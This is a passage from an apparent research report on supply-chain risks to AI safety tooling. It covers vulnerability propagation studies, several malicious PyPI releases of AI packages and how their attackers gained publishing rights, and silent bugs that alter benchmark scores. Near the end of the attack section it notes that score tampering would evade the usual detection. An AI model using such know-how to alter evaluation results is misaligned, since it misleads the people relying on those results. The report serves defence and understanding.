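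The larger number is a poor measure of what people are running. Most of the packages it counts, 100,213 of them, are potentially exposed through urllib3, a library for web requests. A package that requires urllib3 without version limits permits vulnerable releases from years ago as well as the current one, but a new installation gets the current one. The old versions remain mainly in environments that people set up long ago, because pip does not replace an installed version that already satisfies the requirements.

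The researchers' method may also overstate the permitted cases. Pip has to satisfy all the requirements on a package at once, so if one dependency accepts any version of urllib3 and another requires a recent version, pip installs a recent one. Mahon and colleagues describe combining the requirements in this way, but their matching program, as they explain it, checks each one separately and could still record a potential exposure. The total could also be too low, because the list of 67 vulnerabilities is short and the packages that pip could not resolve may contain many more cases. Even an accurate total would include permitted vulnerable versions that users do not run.

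*Cargo Ecosystem Dependency-Vulnerability Knowledge Graph Construction and Vulnerability Propagation Study* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the version-selection rules of Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language. The paper points out that a requirement with only an upper limit seems to include every older version, although the installer would rarely choose one. Using Cargo's rules, the study traced 351 vulnerabilities through 75,922 libraries and found that they spread to 19.78 percent of all versions and 28.61 percent of libraries. The share of libraries is probably higher because a library counts as affected if any one of its versions is.

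Pip's preference for new versions protects users from old flaws but exposes them to new ones. A malicious release or a new bug arrives in the latest version, which pip will nearly always install for anyone installing at that time if the version range allows it. This is how the malicious LiteLLM release reached users who had not pinned the package. Inspect's requirements rarely set an upper limit, so they would do little to keep such a release out. A cooldown reduces this risk by making the installer ignore very recent releases.

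Pinning a dependency to an exact version can lock in a vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source repositories for language models, 33 of which listed their dependencies in a file. In 25 of the 33 (75.8 percent), the file required or permitted at least one vulnerable version. Among exact pins, 19.8 percent specified a vulnerable version, and 28.5 percent of looser ranges included one.

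For a new installation, the pins in Liu and colleagues' sample were probably a greater source of known vulnerabilities than the loose requirements. Liu and colleagues conclude that loose requirements increase the risk, but their figures don't quite show this because they compare guaranteed exposures with potential ones. A pin to a vulnerable version always installs it, whereas a range that includes one usually gives a new user a later version. For example, the repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, pins tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1, which both have known vulnerabilities. Anyone who follows those requirements installs both, however long ago the fixes came out.

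### Tracing the calls

A program can have a faulty version of a package installed without running the faulty code. Researchers can check whether the program could reach that code by using a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They derive the graphs of a package and its dependencies from the code without running it, join them, and look for a path to the faulty function.

In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) studied how vulnerabilities spread through Maven, a large repository of Java packages. They collected about three million package versions released over one year and 1,306 security reports. They identified the vulnerable functions by checking which ones maintainers had changed to fix each flaw. The analysis took two months on a server with 128 processor cores.

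About 40 percent of the package versions had a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Only 1.2 percent of those, roughly 14,000, had a path to the vulnerable code. Most of these paths were short. A search limited to direct dependencies found 56 percent of the affected package versions, and one that went three levels deep found 94 percent.

Tracing the calls also changed which vulnerabilities looked most important. One in netty-codec-http, a library for web traffic, was in the dependencies of 142,177 package versions, but only 90 of them made calls that could reach the vulnerable code. Another, in the XML library dom4j, was in the dependencies of 47,820 package versions, and 1,438 could reach it. A laboratory that ranked its dependencies by how many tools install them could similarly misjudge which are most important.

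Python programs are harder to trace, partly because many packages include compiled libraries written in other languages. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) builds call graphs that continue from the Python code into those libraries. Among the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages, only 1,878 bundle third-party compiled libraries, but they affect 28 percent of PyPI through transitive dependencies.

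The researchers chose ten vulnerabilities in commonly bundled libraries. For nine of them, they took a popular Python package that had shipped the flaw and looked for other packages that pinned a vulnerable version of it. They found 3,831, of which 312, or 8 percent, had a path to the vulnerable code. For one of the nine, nobody had pinned a vulnerable version. The others differed widely:

| Package that shipped the flaw | Packages pinning a vulnerable version | Packages that could reach the flaw |
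|---|---|---|
| pillow | 3,424 | 104 (3%) |
| av | 107 | 57 (53%) |
| igraph | 70 | 2 (3%) |
| netcdf4 | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| pycurl | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| pyside6 | 41 | 32 (78%) |
| tables | 41 | 17 (41%) |
| pymssql | 34 | 29 (85%) |
| All | 3,831 | 312 (8%) |

The 8 percent figure comes mostly from pillow, an image library. Its flaw was in the code that draws fonts, which a program that only opens and resizes pictures probably never uses. Excluding pillow, 51 percent of the packages (208 of 407) could reach the flaw in their dependency. For pymssql, which connects programs to a database, the share was 85 percent. So c depends heavily on whether the fault is in a part of the package that most of its users need.

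Call graphs can include paths that a program never takes, and they can miss calls that are determined only at runtime, as often happens in Python. Alexopoulos and colleagues also note that an attacker may be unable to exploit a function even if the program can reach it.

### Code that runs without a call

For known vulnerabilities, this filter saves a great deal of work, since a laboratory can repair the few flaws its tools can reach before it deals with the rest. It helps little against a malicious release, because an attacker can put harmful code where it will run every time, while an accidental flaw may well lie in a function that few people use.

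When a program first imports a Python module, Python runs the module's main body before the program calls any of its functions. Some packages also run code during installation. Zimmermann and colleagues describe the same problem in npm, where a package's installation script runs with all the user's permissions and JavaScript does not separate one package's privileges from another's after installation. In 2018, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of eslint-scope, part of a code-checking tool, and published a version whose installation script tried to send the user's files to a remote server.

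For a release of this kind, c is close to 1, so the package-level counts that overstate the danger of vulnerabilities are roughly right. If the old versions of pillow had contained malicious start-up code instead of a font flaw, close to 3,424 packages would have been at risk instead of 104. Distance in the dependency graph doesn't reduce the risk, because a package ten levels down can run code at installation even if no program ever imports it.

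An accidental bug is more like a vulnerability in that it can change a tool's result only if the tool uses the faulty code.

### How long a fault lasts

Vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years. In a 2023 study that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, Alfadel, Costa and Shihab examined 1,396 vulnerability reports covering 698 PyPI packages. The median time from the first vulnerable release to public disclosure was 39 months. In 40.86 percent of cases, maintainers released a fix only after disclosure, when attackers could already read about the flaw.

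For the packages that language-model repositories use, Liu and colleagues found a longer median of 56.2 months. They suggest that these packages receive less scrutiny than more mature Python software. But TensorFlow, Django and Ansible account for 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities in the data, so the longer median may reflect the history of those projects more than a lack of scrutiny. Maintainers had fixed 68.9 percent of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and fixed another 28 percent afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. The remaining 3.1 percent had no fix.

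A fix then has to reach the tools that depend on the package. The language-model repositories that moved to a fixed version did so a median of 11 days after its release, and the slowest took 502 days. The median covers only updates that took place. Just 9 of the 52 repositories had accepted any change related to a vulnerability, and the most popular projects made most of those changes. The median leaves out the other 43, which may have updated for other reasons or not at all.

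Lock files further delay the adoption of fixes, and sometimes no fix exists. For most of the period that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, between 30 and 40 percent of npm packages depended on code with a publicly reported vulnerability that had no fix yet.

### What carries over to safety tools

None of these researchers studied AI safety tools as a group, so their findings carry over to different degrees. They found that dependencies concentrate on a few packages in npm, the PyTorch network and language-model software. This also applies to safety tools, since the eight safety-related tools compared earlier all install numpy and PyYAML. The map by Hu and colleagues is less useful for identifying these packages because they tried to exclude general-purpose software, so it may omit small utilities such as psutil, whose reach is easy to overlook.

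The rules for choosing versions apply fully to safety researchers, who use the same pip as everybody else. The percentages transfer much less well, because Mahon and colleagues give every PyPI package equal weight, whether it has ten users or ten million, and a great many are abandoned or experimental. A laboratory's own environment isn't a package on PyPI, so it appears in none of these studies. It could be safer than the average package because somebody maintains a lock file, or more exposed because that file is a year out of date.

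The low rates from the call-tracing studies are a particularly poor guide to bugs that change results. Many of the flaws in those studies are in code that handles unusual inputs, such as malformed XML or fonts. A bug that changes a test score is likely to be in the code that prepares the questions, runs the model or grades the answers, and a harness may run that code for every item. For such a bug, c could be closer to pymssql's 85 percent than to pillow's 3 percent, though c is still zero if the harness installs the faulty package but never uses it.

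Vulnerability databases are also a poor source of evidence on silent errors. The most common type in Liu and colleagues' data is denial of service, with 262 of the 890 cases. These flaws let an attacker crash a program or make it hang, which its users would notice. None of the ten most common types consists simply of returning a wrong number. The studies therefore provide much evidence of how a fault can spread, but almost none of how often packages contain silent errors.

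Fixes for silent errors probably also spread slowly, and may take longer to be adopted than fixes for vulnerabilities. A serious vulnerability usually gets a public advisory, which automatic tools can match against a laboratory's installed packages, while a numerical bug may get one line in the release notes. The most downloaded version of Inspect in a recent quarter was dozens of releases behind the latest, which suggests that many users don't upgrade without a reason. Upgrading removes a vulnerability from the laboratory's systems, but a score that a faulty version produced stays wrong until somebody runs the test again.

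## Documented compromises of AI packages

Attackers published malicious releases of at least four AI packages on PyPI between March and November 2026, and compromised one of them, LiteLLM, twice. Users downloaded the first malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. One affected company supplied training data to several leading AI laboratories.

### The first LiteLLM compromise

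The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner for known software vulnerabilities that LiteLLM's developers ran as part of their automated build process. On 19 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP replaced published versions of Trivy with ones that stole secrets from the build systems running them, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one version, and TeamPCP stole a PyPI upload token, a long-lived credential that lets anyone who holds it publish new versions of a package.

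At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the group used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 13 minutes later it published 1.82.8. Both versions collected passwords, API keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 did this whenever Python started, including during installation with pip. Version 1.82.7 did it only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which companies use to route many users' requests to models. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of the attack, concludes that developers who had 1.82.7 but used only the ordinary library were not affected. The malicious code therefore ran on close to 100 percent of 1.82.8 installations and a smaller share of 1.82.7 installations.

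The attackers uploaded both versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's usual release process. Neither version had a matching release in the project's public code repository. Anyone who compared PyPI with the repository could have seen this, but pip doesn't check for it.

Users noticed the malware because a mistake in its code made version 1.82.8 keep starting new copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources and crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that with better code the attackers would still have been stealing secrets undetected. Bot accounts also flooded the GitHub discussion. FutureSearch cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy, who found that 76 percent of these accounts had also helped drown out the earlier warnings about Trivy.

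According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the releases, blocking further downloads, 1 hour 12 minutes after that. The exposure window was 2 hours 32 minutes, which differs from the sum of the two intervals because of rounding. Users sent 13 reports in all.

Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, so the attacker has to persuade people to install it. LiteLLM, by contrast, already had millions of users. PyPI's staff describe a cycle in which attackers use credentials from one compromised package to take over others, as happened with Trivy and LiteLLM. Tokens exposed through Trivy also led to malicious releases of Telnyx, a package for a telecommunications service. Those releases stayed up longer, for 3 hours 42 minutes, and the first report came after 1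 hour 45 minutes. PyPI's system then quarantined them automatically, based on reports from trusted researchers.

LiteLLM's developers stopped publishing new versions and brought in Mandiant, Google's security investigators. They resumed publishing on 30 March with version 1.83.0, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed that work (LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*). The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM from its official Docker image, a ready-made copy with all its dependencies, because the developers pin the versions that go into the image.

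### Counting the downloads

PyPI used the download figures to estimate how many installations would accept any new release. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week, or about 1,700 a minute. Over the 152 minutes of the exposure window, the calculation is:

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 expected downloads of all versions

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 46 percent

PyPI reports that 40 to 50 percent of installations are unpinned and fetch the latest version. The calculated share is 53 percent at 15 million downloads a week and 39 percent at 20 million, so the published range is about right for those inputs.

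The rate of 1,700 downloads a minute is the estimate's weakest input, because it is an average that includes nights and weekends. The attack took place on a Tuesday during European working hours, when downloads were probably above average. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, or about 2,250 a minute, which would lower the unpinned share to 35 percent. The estimate is also a poor guide to how many organizations were exposed, because automated systems inflate download counts.

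FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads (14,532 of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of 1.82.8), far fewer than PyPI did. Willison (2026) credits FutureSearch's count to Daniel Hnyk. The two counts differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch counted downloads over 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, because it understood that PyPI had quarantined the releases at 11:25. LiteLLM's developers also wrote that the packages were live for about 40 minutes.

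By PyPI's timeline, counting from the first upload, the first report of the releases reached PyPI at about 11:58, after 11:25, and the quarantine came at about 13:11. The two timelines conflict, and PyPI's is more likely to be right because PyPI carried out the quarantine and published its account later. The two download counts are easier to reconcile. FutureSearch's total works out to about 1,020 downloads a minute. The remaining 72,000 in PyPI's total would have come over the next 106 minutes, at about 680 a minute. The rate may have fallen because warnings were spreading.

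FutureSearch also found that 2,054 (88 percent) of the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency would have accepted a malicious version. It did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

| What the package required | Packages | Accepted a malicious version? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, with no version limits | 283 (12%) | yes |
| a minimum version only | 1,388 (59%) | yes |
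| a maximum version, but one above 1.82.8 | 383 (16%) | yes |
| a maximum version below 1.82.7 | 74 (3%) | no |
| one exact, safe version | 209 (9%) | no |

Of the 457 packages with a maximum version, 383 had one that was too high to exclude the malicious releases. Developers typically set a maximum to avoid the next major version, which might change how the package works, but these attackers numbered their releases as ordinary small updates.

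The 88 percent is much higher than PyPI's 40 to 50 percent because FutureSearch counted all packages equally and looked only at what their metadata allowed. PyPI's estimate covers actual downloads, many of them by users whose lock files override those loose requirements. FutureSearch found signs of this: downloads of safe versions came disproportionately through uv, a newer installer that creates lock files, while downloads of the malicious versions came disproportionately through pip. The developers of the 2,054 packages had mostly followed the packaging guide's advice to leave exact pins to users, but by PyPI's estimate about half of those users had not set any.

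### Mercor and its customers

The best-known victim is Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor had confirmed a security breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Mercor also said outside investigators were examining the breach.

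Most of the details about what the attackers took come from the attackers. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about these claims. It was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, although researchers at the security company Wiz believed TeamPCP had begun working with the group. Nolan treats as unconfirmed the reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and secret AI projects.

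By 4 April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Wired. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its Mercor projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure, though according to the article's summary, the breach led to an investigation there as well.

The article's account of the breach is partly unreliable. It dates the malicious releases to 27 March, which is three days too late. It also first presents the four terabytes as Mercor's own finding, then attributes the contents to court filings and the hackers' claims. A class action lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that Mercor's poor security exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The firmly established facts are that Mercor suffered a breach and connected it to LiteLLM, and that OpenAI was investigating.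 The evidence for Meta's pause comes from press reports.

The LiteLLM compromise is the closest public case of one package affecting several AI laboratories, and it harmed them through a supplier, Mercor. A laboratory with LiteLLM on none of its own machines could still have had to find out what Mercor had lost. A dependency graph of the laboratory's tools would not have shown the connection, because the vulnerable installation was Mercor's. Counts of shared packages can therefore understate how much of the field a single bad release affects.

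The main danger to the laboratories was a loss of secrecy. Mercor knew how its customers selected and labeled data, and that information could be valuable to a competitor. None of the reports describes a change to the training data, which would have threatened safety research more directly because it could have altered the models.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process and adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets a named build workflow upload to PyPI using short-lived credentials. On 21 October 2026, an attacker used the official release process to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

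*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone on the project accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The developers noticed quickly, removed the file and decided to revoke the keys in it, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the system and found a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. This credential gave the attacker control of all the project's code repositories and, soon after, of two engineers' credentials.

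A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' credentials. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's credential would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, and they think the attacker used the engineers' accounts to attract less attention.

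The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and Docker images followed six minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). LiteLLM's developers in California, where it was early morning, learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because the developers first had to wake the people who could remove them.

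The exposure window on PyPI was about 1 hour 44 minutes, shorter than in March because detection was faster. The first report came after 27 minutes instead of 79, but the time from that report to the quarantine rose slightly, from 72 minutes to 77.

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) confirmed for Microsoft, in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, that version 1.107.0 stole credentials and could load more code from the attacker. Like version 1.82.8 in March, it ran in any Python process on the affected system, even one that never used LiteLLM. Within LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker mainly looked for tokens used to pay for access to AI models. Enterprise customers with a private version of LiteLLM were not affected.

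Two safeguards that would have helped in March failed in October. The official Docker image was safe in March but contained the malicious code in October. In March, a careful user could also have seen that the PyPI release had not come through the project's usual process, but the October release had. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a valid signature showed only that the pipeline had produced the file. FutureSearch wrote in March that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the first attack, which may be true, but the method offers much less protection once an attacker controls the trusted workflow.

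Ten days after the October downloads, no public count had appeared, and Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the bad version. If users had downloaded it at the average rate of the March releases, about 780 a minute, the total would be about 81,000. The real number could be well above or below that, depending on how popular LiteLLM had become since March and how many of its users had started to pin their package versions.

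### Microsoft's agent-framework

Four weeks later, attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source package for building AI agents. Version 1.26.1 appeared on 17 November at 20:35 UTC, and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both stole credentials every time Python started, even in programs that did not use the package. The Hacker News reported in *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) that they also requested new access tokens from the cloud services a machine was connected to, so changing the stored passwords afterwards would not have been enough.

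The releases came from Microsoft's official publisher account on PyPI. When the first reports appeared, nobody had publicly explained how the attackers gained access to it. They evidently still had access after PyPI quarantined the first version, because they then released the second. PyPI then quarantined the publisher, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026).

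Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the exposure window at roughly 21:20, about 45 minutes after the first upload. Anyone who installed the package in that time without pinning a version was at risk. Automated build systems were particularly exposed, since they often hold credentials for an organization's cloud services. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month, which averages to only about 200 downloads of all versions in 45 minutes, though Aikido warns that even a window this short adds up. OpenSourceMalware cautions against treating general download figures as a count of victims, and no count of the malicious installations exists. Still, the number was almost certainly far smaller than for LiteLLM in March, even though the package came from a much larger company.

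### Training packages and older cases

In 2026, attackers also compromised Lightning, or PyTorch Lightning, which is mainly a training tool, unlike LiteLLM and agent-framework. It organizes the code that researchers write to train models with PyTorch. On 30 April, attackers who had taken over its publisher account released versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which stole developers' credentials and published infected versions of other packages, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the public advisory, rates the compromise 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

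Costa reports in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that PyPI quarantined the releases within hours. Like the March LiteLLM releases, they bypassed the project's build system and had no counterpart on GitHub. The malicious code ran when a program imported the package, so a machine that had installed Lightning without using it would have been safe. This would have protected few users, because people who install a training package generally use it.

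Eleven days later, researchers at Aikido discovered a campaign that had put malicious code into more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the two was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which the French AI company Mistral provides for sending requests to its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack cites a headline that lists Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' outputs, among the campaign's victims, so the other PyPI package may have come from that company. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs mistralai.

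In December 2022, an attacker published a malicious package on PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's dependencies. Linux users who installed PyTorch's nightly build, an unfinished version that the project updates daily, could receive the malicious package because pip chose it over the real one. The package sent files and system information to the attacker and remained available for about five days over Christmas. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

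In December 2024, an attacker exploited a weakness in the automated build process of Ultralytics, a package for recognizing objects in images, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The first was available for about 12 hours. More malicious versions appeared two days later, published with an upload token the project had failed to revoke. LiteLLM's developers made a similar mistake in 2026.

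### The cases compared

| Package and date | How the attacker could publish | Time available | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, Dec 2022 | used the name of a dependency | about 5 days | stole files and system information | unclear |
| Ultralytics, Dec 2024 | weak build process, then an unrevoked token | about 12 hours (first version) | mined cryptocurrency | users noticed |
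| LiteLLM, Mar 2026 | token stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | stole credentials | crashes caused by a bug in the malware |
| Telnyx, Mar 2026 | token stolen through Trivy | 3 h 42 min | stole credentials | reports from trusted researchers |
| Lightning, Apr 2026 | compromised publisher account | "within hours" | stole credentials, infected other packages | unclear |
| mistralai, May 2026 | unclear | unclear | stole credentials | security researchers |
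| LiteLLM, Oct 2026 | unrevoked key, then the official release process | 1 h 44 min (Docker images 2 h 34 min) | stole credentials, loaded further code | a security researcher |
| agent-framework, Nov 2026 | official publisher account, access unexplained | about 45 min | stole credentials | security companies |

In most of these cases, the attackers obtained someone's publishing rights and didn't need a flaw in the package's code. The number of people who could publish a package and how well they protected their credentials mattered more than the quality of the code.

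The time a bad release was available measures only how long new users could download it. An installer's cache or a Docker image built that day could reintroduce it later. Attackers can also keep using stolen credentials until somebody revokes them. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that had been public since May.

### Stolen credentials and altered results

None of the published accounts of these attacks describes an altered evaluation score, dataset or research result. The attackers wanted credentials or, with Ultralytics, computing power. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence that the code in the releases themselves did not alter results, because outside researchers examined several of the releases closely. Eight security companies published reports on agent-framework alone, and at least one of them would probably have noticed code that searched for evaluation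 results and changed them.

The evidence about what happened after the initial theft is much weaker. LiteLLM 1.107.0 could load further code, so analyzing the release can't establish everything that ran on a victim's machine. Stolen credentials can also let an attacker change the code or data those credentials protect, and a victim may not notice the change or may choose not to disclose it. Besides Mercor, supposedly thousands of companies were affected, and very few of them have said anything publicly about what they lost.

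These compromises could also have affected test results unintentionally. Secret cryptocurrency mining slows other programs on a machine, so a model working under a time limit might solve fewer problems. The March LiteLLM malware could crash a machine in the middle of a test, though a researcher would notice and rerun the test.

These attacks also provide little evidence about what someone who wanted to change a safety score would do, because the attackers had other motives. Credentials are valuable to any criminal who can sell them or use them for extortion, while few people would profit from a false score. Score tampering would also be harder to detect by the methods that worked in these cases. Security researchers look for code that collects passwords and sends them to unfamiliar addresses, and users notice crashes and slow machines. A malicious release could change a number in a file without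 producing any of those signs.

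## How a package can change a result without an error

Ordinary bugs in shared packages have lowered benchmark scores, distorted training and spoiled interpretability experiments without producing an error message. These bugs can occur at five stages: when software prepares the prompt, when the model computes its reply, when a scorer grades the answer, when a researcher reads activations, and when training updates the model's weights.

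### Preparing the prompt

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software also adds special tokens, such as a marker for the beginning of the text. A model that always saw this marker in training may do worse without it. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), by the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, lists eight problems with Google's Gemma models and the code for running them. The first is the need to add the opening marker.

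*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same omission later affected Gemma 3 in vLLM and lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. vLLM's developers confirmed the cause.

Harnesses usually send a model many prompts at once, and the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to make them all the same length. This padding should not affect the answers, but *Bug Report* (atbolsh, 2026) describes a Gemma 4 prompt for which seven filler tokens changed the model's most likely next token to an audio marker. Slightly more or less padding did not cause this change. Transformers 5.13.1 and 5.14.1 gave bit-identical results, including the fault.

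This is one user's report about one prompt that combined text with other media. If the report is right, a model's answer to a question can depend on which other questions are in the same batch. Two laboratories with identical packages could then get different scores because they chose different batch sizes.

### The 2023 disagreement over MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored much lower there than in Meta's paper. The test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In a discussion titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user wrote that HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, gave roughly the published score.

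Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU: the original code from the test's creators, HELM, and lm-eval, which the leaderboard used. Six of the eight models it tested show the pattern:

| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
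| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B lost about 15 points under lm-eval and fell behind Falcon 40B, while the weakest models gained. GPT-NeoX 20B, for example, scored 33 percent under lm-eval but close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, under the other two programs. Because some scores fell and others rose, adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected the leaderboard.

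The programs used different rules to determine the model's answer. The original code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so a model that gave some unrelated word a higher probability got no credit. The lm-eval code compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly. For example, lm-eval left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

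Scoring the full answers probably caused most of the gap. HELM and the original code also differed in their prompts and scoring, yet their results were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models.

None of the three methods was clearly a bug, but a reader who compared a leaderboard score with a published one would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The lm-eval method dated from January 2023 or earlier. Volunteers changed it to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the whole leaderboard. Users could not have found the problem from the leaderboard alone, because it used lm-eval for every model. They found it because Meta had published a score from different code.

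A year later, people were still using more than one method to run MMLU. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the test on major models, using the same prompts for all except Claude, and compared the results with the scores developers had reported. HELM again required the model to write the letter of its answer. Stanford noted that this differed from the methods used by both the original code and the Open LLM Leaderboard.

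### Extracting an answer from free text

When a model writes a full response, the scorer has to find the answer in it. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) advises users testing commercial chat models to run only ten items first and look at a few outputs to confirm that extraction and scoring work. Since July 2025, the harness has let users specify where a model's reasoning ends so that it can be removed before scoring. Without that setting, a scorer might take a number from the middle of the reasoning as the final answer.

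A correct scorer can also give the wrong grade because of a fault elsewhere. Some of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied produced malformed data or broken tool calls (a tool call is a model's request to run a program). In a test of hacking ability, a harness would probably count a broken call as the model's failure, so the model would appear less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

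### Computing the reply

Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang gain much of their speed by reorganizing a model's calculations. Gu and colleagues collected 90 reports of silent errors, 48 from vLLM and 42 from SGLang, and analyzed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, in 43.8 percent of cases, was text that looked normal but scored worse on benchmarks.

One of these errors affected Gemma 3 in vLLM. Some of the model's layers use a sliding window, which limits them to the most recent tokens, while others can use the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer. Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, dropped by nearly 30 percent.

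Despite the fault, Gemma 3 still wrote fluent text in vLLM. When asked for the total cost of a food order, it worked through the problem step by step and answered $100. In Transformers, the same model followed a similar layout and answered $29. Developers noticed that Gemma 3 was less accurate in vLLM than in Transformers, but they pursued wrong explanations for months before finding the cause.

Both lm-eval and Lighteval can use vLLM to run a model, so the fault in vLLM could have given two researchers similarly low scores for Gemma 3 even if they used different harnesses. EleutherAI warns that vLLM occasionally differs from Transformers, but the warning gives little idea of how large the difference can be.

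Other errors appeared only in certain configurations. Llama 4 lost accuracy when vLLM split each layer's work across several processors, and Qwen3.5-4B produced garbled output when SGLang split the work across two. A laboratory that tested these engines on only one processor would have missed both errors.

Gu and colleagues attribute 30.6 percent of cases to the engine's general logic, 25.5 percent to the model's definition or configuration, and 24.5 percent to kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. In the remaining 19.4 percent, the logic was correct and the differences came from rounding.

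Rounding matters because many models use bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. One Gemma model scales its inputs by the square root of 3,072, which is about 55.4256, but Unsloth points out that bfloat16 stores it as 55.5. Small differences can build up over many operations. In one case, vLLM kept a running total in bfloat16, and a text-comparison model's results stopped matching those from Transformers.

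Differences between engines can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers while another updates the model, and the update depends on the probability of each generated token. A user reported in *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs* that vLLM and Transformers sometimes gave very different probabilities and that training was sensitive to the gap. The first reply asked how the user had calculated the Transformers probabilities, so part of the gap may have come from the way the user compared the two.

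### Reading activations

In July 2025, Transformers 4.54 changed how layers in the Qwen and Llama models return their activations. The layers had previously returned them inside a tuple, a Python container for several items, but now returned them directly. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, which kept running despite the change.

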